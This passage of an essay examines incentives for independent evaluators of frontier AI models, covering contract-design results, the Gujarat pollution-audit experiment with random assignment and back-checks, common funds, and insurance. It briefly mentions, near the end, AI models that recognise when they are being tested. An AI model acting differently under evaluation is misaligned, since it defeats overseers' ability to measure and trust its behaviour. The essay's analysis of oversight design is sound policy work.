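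Honest bidding is possible in their model if a higher bid never reduces a principal's chance of benefiting from success. Suppose the probability of a successful evaluation rises from 50 to 90 per cent once an insurer bids at least $2 million. An insurer that values success at $5 million then pays about $890,000 if the evaluation succeeds, or $800,000 on average, and it would pay the same if it valued success at $50 million. This payment rule gives the insurer no reason to misstate its value, but it can leave the broker with too little money to pay the agents.

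If someone covers the deficit, the broker can achieve at least a fixed fraction of the best result possible when the budget for paying the agents equals the principals' total value. If the broker has to balance its budget, no deterministic contract guarantees any fixed fraction of that result, however small, even if the benchmark's budget is only the largest single principal's value. Randomized contracts do better, but their worst-case loss still grows with the number of agents. The proof for deterministic contracts needs only two agents, but it does not settle the case of a single evaluator.

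Shi and colleagues avoid this by using a lower benchmark. Suppose a successful evaluation is worth 10, 6, 5 and 1 to four principals, a total of 22. A seller who charges a single fixed price and sells to at least two of them can collect at most 15, by charging three of them 5 each. The new benchmark budget is a quarter of that, or 3.75. The proposed contract splits the principals at random into two groups and uses one group's bids to set a toll for the other. It can guarantee a fraction of the new benchmark that does not depend on the number of agents.

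This contract also relies on denying the benefits to principals who don't pay. That might be acceptable for a confidential assessment, but it would defeat the purpose of a public safety report, which should also protect people who paid nothing.

The VCG contracts and the broker both get principals to report their values honestly, but they don't get the evaluator to report its findings honestly. If a developer would gain $5 million from having a dangerous model cleared, it does best to report that value, and the contract then counts the $5 million in favour of a false report. These designs could help several buyers decide how much testing to commission, but they would still need accuracy payments to reward truthful findings.

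### Principals who pool their results

The principals can also combine evidence about the evaluator from several pieces of work. Bhaskar and colleagues (November 2026) study principals who each have a separate project with the same agent. The principals share all the results with each other and write one contract to maximise their total payoff.

In their smallest example, scaled here to dollars, each of two principals has a project worth $1 million if it succeeds. Careful work costs the agent about $56,000 per project and raises the chance of success from a third to a half. The agent's pay can't fall below zero. A principal acting alone has to pay $333,000 for success to get careful work, and keeps $333,000 on average. Acting together, the principals can pay the agent $800,000 if both projects succeed and nothing otherwise. The agent then works carefully on both, and the principals keep an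 average of $800,000 in total instead of $667,000.

The advantage grows with the number of projects, because chance has less effect on the overall confirmation rate. Suppose an evaluator does 100 separate evaluations, and independent teams repeat some tests from each. Thorough work has a 90 per cent chance of being confirmed, and quick work 50 per cent. If the clients pay only when at least 80 of the 100 are confirmed, an evaluator that is always thorough gets paid 99.9 per cent of the time, and one that is always quick almost never does. The evaluator might still do quick work on a few. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that with enough identical projects, the principals can get arbitrarily close to the full value of the work minus its cost, leaving the agent hardly any rent.

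Even two identical principals can sometimes raise their total payoff almost n-fold by cooperating, where n is the number of actions available to the agent on each project. But the best contract is hard to compute when the projects differ, and the gains are small if cooperation can change the total payment only by a small fixed amount. If cooperation can instead change the payment by a small percentage, nearly all of the gain is sometimes possible.

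Such pooling suits an evaluator that assesses many models for many clients. It helps less with a single report on one frontier model that the developer, the insurer and the regulator all read, because the evaluator makes a single choice about how hard to work.

Rival developers might refuse to write a joint contract, but they may not need one. Costa Lima and colleagues find that, under certain conditions, principals with separate projects will share their results voluntarily. To see why, suppose that in the same example only the first principal reveals its result. The second can stop paying $333,000 for its own success and instead pay $667,000 when both projects succeed. Its average cost stays at $167,000, but its bonus now also gives the agent a reason to work on the first project. The first principal can therefore cut its payment for success from $333,000 to $111,000, which lowers its average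 cost from $167,000 to $56,000.

Sharing is therefore each principal's best choice whether or not the other reciprocates, as long as the recipient uses the information in a way that helps one principal without hurting the other. Costa Lima and colleagues give examples of banks that lend to the same borrower and drug companies that use the same contractor for clinical trials. When both principals share, they do as well as if they had merged, so Costa Lima and colleagues suggest that competition authorities should watch informal sharing as well as mergers. Rival AI developers that pooled their evaluation results might need legal permission.

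Their model assumes that a principal can withhold a result but not falsify it, and that the projects are independent. Maier and Ottaviani found that sharing results can reduce total welfare when the principals depend on one shared effort and the agent is risk-averse.

Forcing rivals to share evidence can also backfire. Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, study competing firms that each hold part of the evidence about risky customers they have in common, such as possible money launderers. They identify conditions under which requiring the firms to share everything, without giving them a reason to share truthfully, leaves society worse off than no sharing. In their model, acting on a warning also destroys information, much as blocking an AI model leaves the warning about it untested. They illustrate the results with synthetic transactions, so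 the size of any such loss in AI remains unknown.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required its more polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to both the plant and the state regulator.

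The system already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors had to be certified by the regulator, which reviewed each certificate every two years and could withdraw it for false reports. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and each audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year. But the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use against polluters, so it reviewed them mostly as a formality. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, well below the estimated cost of taking all the measurements, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

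Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. It covered all 473 plants that were subject to these private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and plants had to use the auditor they were given.
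- A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. These back-checks were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

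The researchers also ordered back-checks at plants under the old system, without telling the auditors, and found widespread falsification. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

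Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent, to about 5 per cent of readings. But for soot and dust, 39 per cent of auditors' readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of back-checks.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system than under the old one, so attracting more honest firms can't fully explain the improvement. Higher income alone can't explain it either, because a firm could have spent the extra money on better work for all its clients. The researchers had fewer observations when they compared each firm's readings directly with back-checks, and the difference within firms was no longer statistically clear.

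Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The estimated reduction falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap a few extreme readings at plants under the old system, but they argue that those readings were genuine because the plants had a record of violations.

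Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts only as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, with no similar jump at the other plants. This is some evidence that accuracy pay had an effect, but it is weaker than the main comparison because everyone under the new system began receiving accuracy pay at the same time.

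The parts probably depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors without enough money to do the work. The regulator seems to have found the results convincing. In January 2015 it adopted random assignment and accuracy checks, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study.

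### Assigned evaluators and a common fund

In the earlier repeat-business example, random assignment would cut the implicit bonus for leniency from $600,000 to zero, so even a small chance of discovery would make lying unprofitable.

Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the trial, but frontier AI has only a handful of evaluators with the necessary skills and security, and some specialise in one kind of risk. A random draw could send an expert in deceptive behaviour to assess biological weapons risks. A regulator could instead draw from a short list for each kind of test. Developers would need a way to object to an evaluator that worked for a rival or couldn't protect their secrets, but an unlimited right to object would let them choose their own evaluator again. The regulator might require them to state their reasons and accept the second name drawn.

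A common fund would pay the evaluator in place of the developer being evaluated. The fund resembles Bernheim and Whinston's intermediary if it alone can contract with the evaluators. The money could still come from developers, for example through a levy on the computing power they use for training. A compulsory levy would avoid the free-riding that occurs when each party hopes the others will pay for testing. The Gujarat experiment did not test this way of raising money, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves.

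The fund's managers would have considerable power because they would decide what to test and how much to pay. If the six companies that signed the White House accord controlled the fund, it would serve their joint interest, which doesn't include the interests of most victims of an accident. A public body could take account of victims, but it could also have a regulator's excessive caution or a government's wish to favour national companies. Donors already provide a voluntary version of such a fund for evaluators like METR, though they can stop giving at any time.

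Flat pay gives an evaluator no reason to test hard, so the fund would also need to have tests repeated and to pay for accuracy. In Gujarat, colleges could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, a median of ten days after the auditor did. An independent team can similarly ask an AI model the same fixed set of questions again. An open-ended search is much harder to repeat, because another skilled team might reasonably look somewhere else.

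Some weaknesses would remain. Plants in both groups knew when the auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls that day, and AI models that recognise tests present a similar problem. Random assignment also would not force a developer to give the evaluator useful access, so a regulator would have to set minimum terms of access and penalise developers that refused them.

### Bans on pay that depends on the result

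A simpler rule would forbid paying an evaluator according to what it reports. Regulators have tried something similar with credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues note that in 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required upfront payment for ratings.

Such a ban would not change the main pressures on frontier evaluators, which come from wanting future work and access. It would also stop an insurer from paying them a bounty for each flaw they find. This might reduce exaggeration, but it would remove a reason to search for flaws.

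A rule against all variable pay would be too broad, because it would forbid Gujarat's accuracy bonuses. Those bonuses rewarded auditors for readings that matched the back-checks, whether the readings were high or low. A better rule would allow payments for accuracy but forbid payments that depend only on the auditor's conclusion. It would also have to stop developers from refunding auditors' penalties for inaccuracy, which the developer did in the earlier example.

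### The case for verifiers that developers choose

Some proposals would let developers keep choosing their evaluator. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who helped develop the idea of regulatory markets, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, both favour licensed private verifiers that compete for developers' business. Hadfield would require developers to use one, while Ball would make it voluntary and give certified developers some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

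The case for private verifiers rests largely on expertise. Governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, and their detailed rules can go out of date before they take effect. Private verifiers can pay higher salaries, and competition gives them an incentive to invent better and cheaper tests. A central fund that assigned work at a flat price would weaken that incentive, because a better method would not win an evaluator more clients. Officials would also find it easier to supervise five verifiers than every new model.

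Auditors in the old Gujarat system had licences and competed for clients, yet they falsified nearly a third of their readings. Supporters could fairly reply that the regulator hardly used its power to withdraw certificates. But it had little chance of using that power well without back-checks, which would be just as necessary for AI. A government could also give developers a reason to avoid careless verifiers by ending a developer's legal protection when its verifier loses its licence.

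The two approaches could be combined. Private verifiers could compete to join a licensed list, and a regulator could then assign them to developers and give more work to the most accurate. Developers would still pay, through a levy, and verifiers would still gain by inventing better tests. But developers could no longer pick the verifier that suited them. Letting them do so is the part of Hadfield's and Ball's proposals that most threatens honest reporting.

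### Compulsory insurance

If governments required developers to insure themselves, as AI Frontiers proposes, the insurer could choose the evaluator and recover the cost through the premium. The evaluator would then depend on the insurer for future work, and the insurer loses money when a report is too favourable.

Developers might look for the most lenient insurer, just as they might look for the most lenient auditor. But an insurer that underestimated the risk of ordinary accidents would lose money on claims. This gives compulsory insurance an advantage over verifiers that bear no losses, at least where accidents are frequent enough to show who judges risk well.

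The requirement increases the parties' total stake only when the developer could not have paid for an accident in full. If it could have paid, insurance only moves the loss from the developer to its insurer. Compulsory cover would therefore improve incentives most around start-ups with few assets. For a company the size of Alphabet, the main benefit would be that an insurer chose the evaluator.

Caps on insurance cover are a more serious objection. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe, and better testing would halve that chance. The testing would be worth $250 million to society, but only $10 million to an insurer whose liability stopped at $20 billion, the limit Trout estimated. So the insurer might want an honest report but still pay for far too little testing.

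One catastrophe could also affect many of an insurer's customers at once, so insurers might charge very high premiums, exclude the worst harms or refuse to offer cover. A law could prohibit exclusions, but insurers still couldn't pay losses larger than their capital. If the government promised to pay everything above the cap, victims would be better protected, but the insurer would have no more reason than before to search for catastrophic flaws. The government would then need to commission tests for those flaws itself, or charge the insurer and the developer for the risk taxpayers had taken on.
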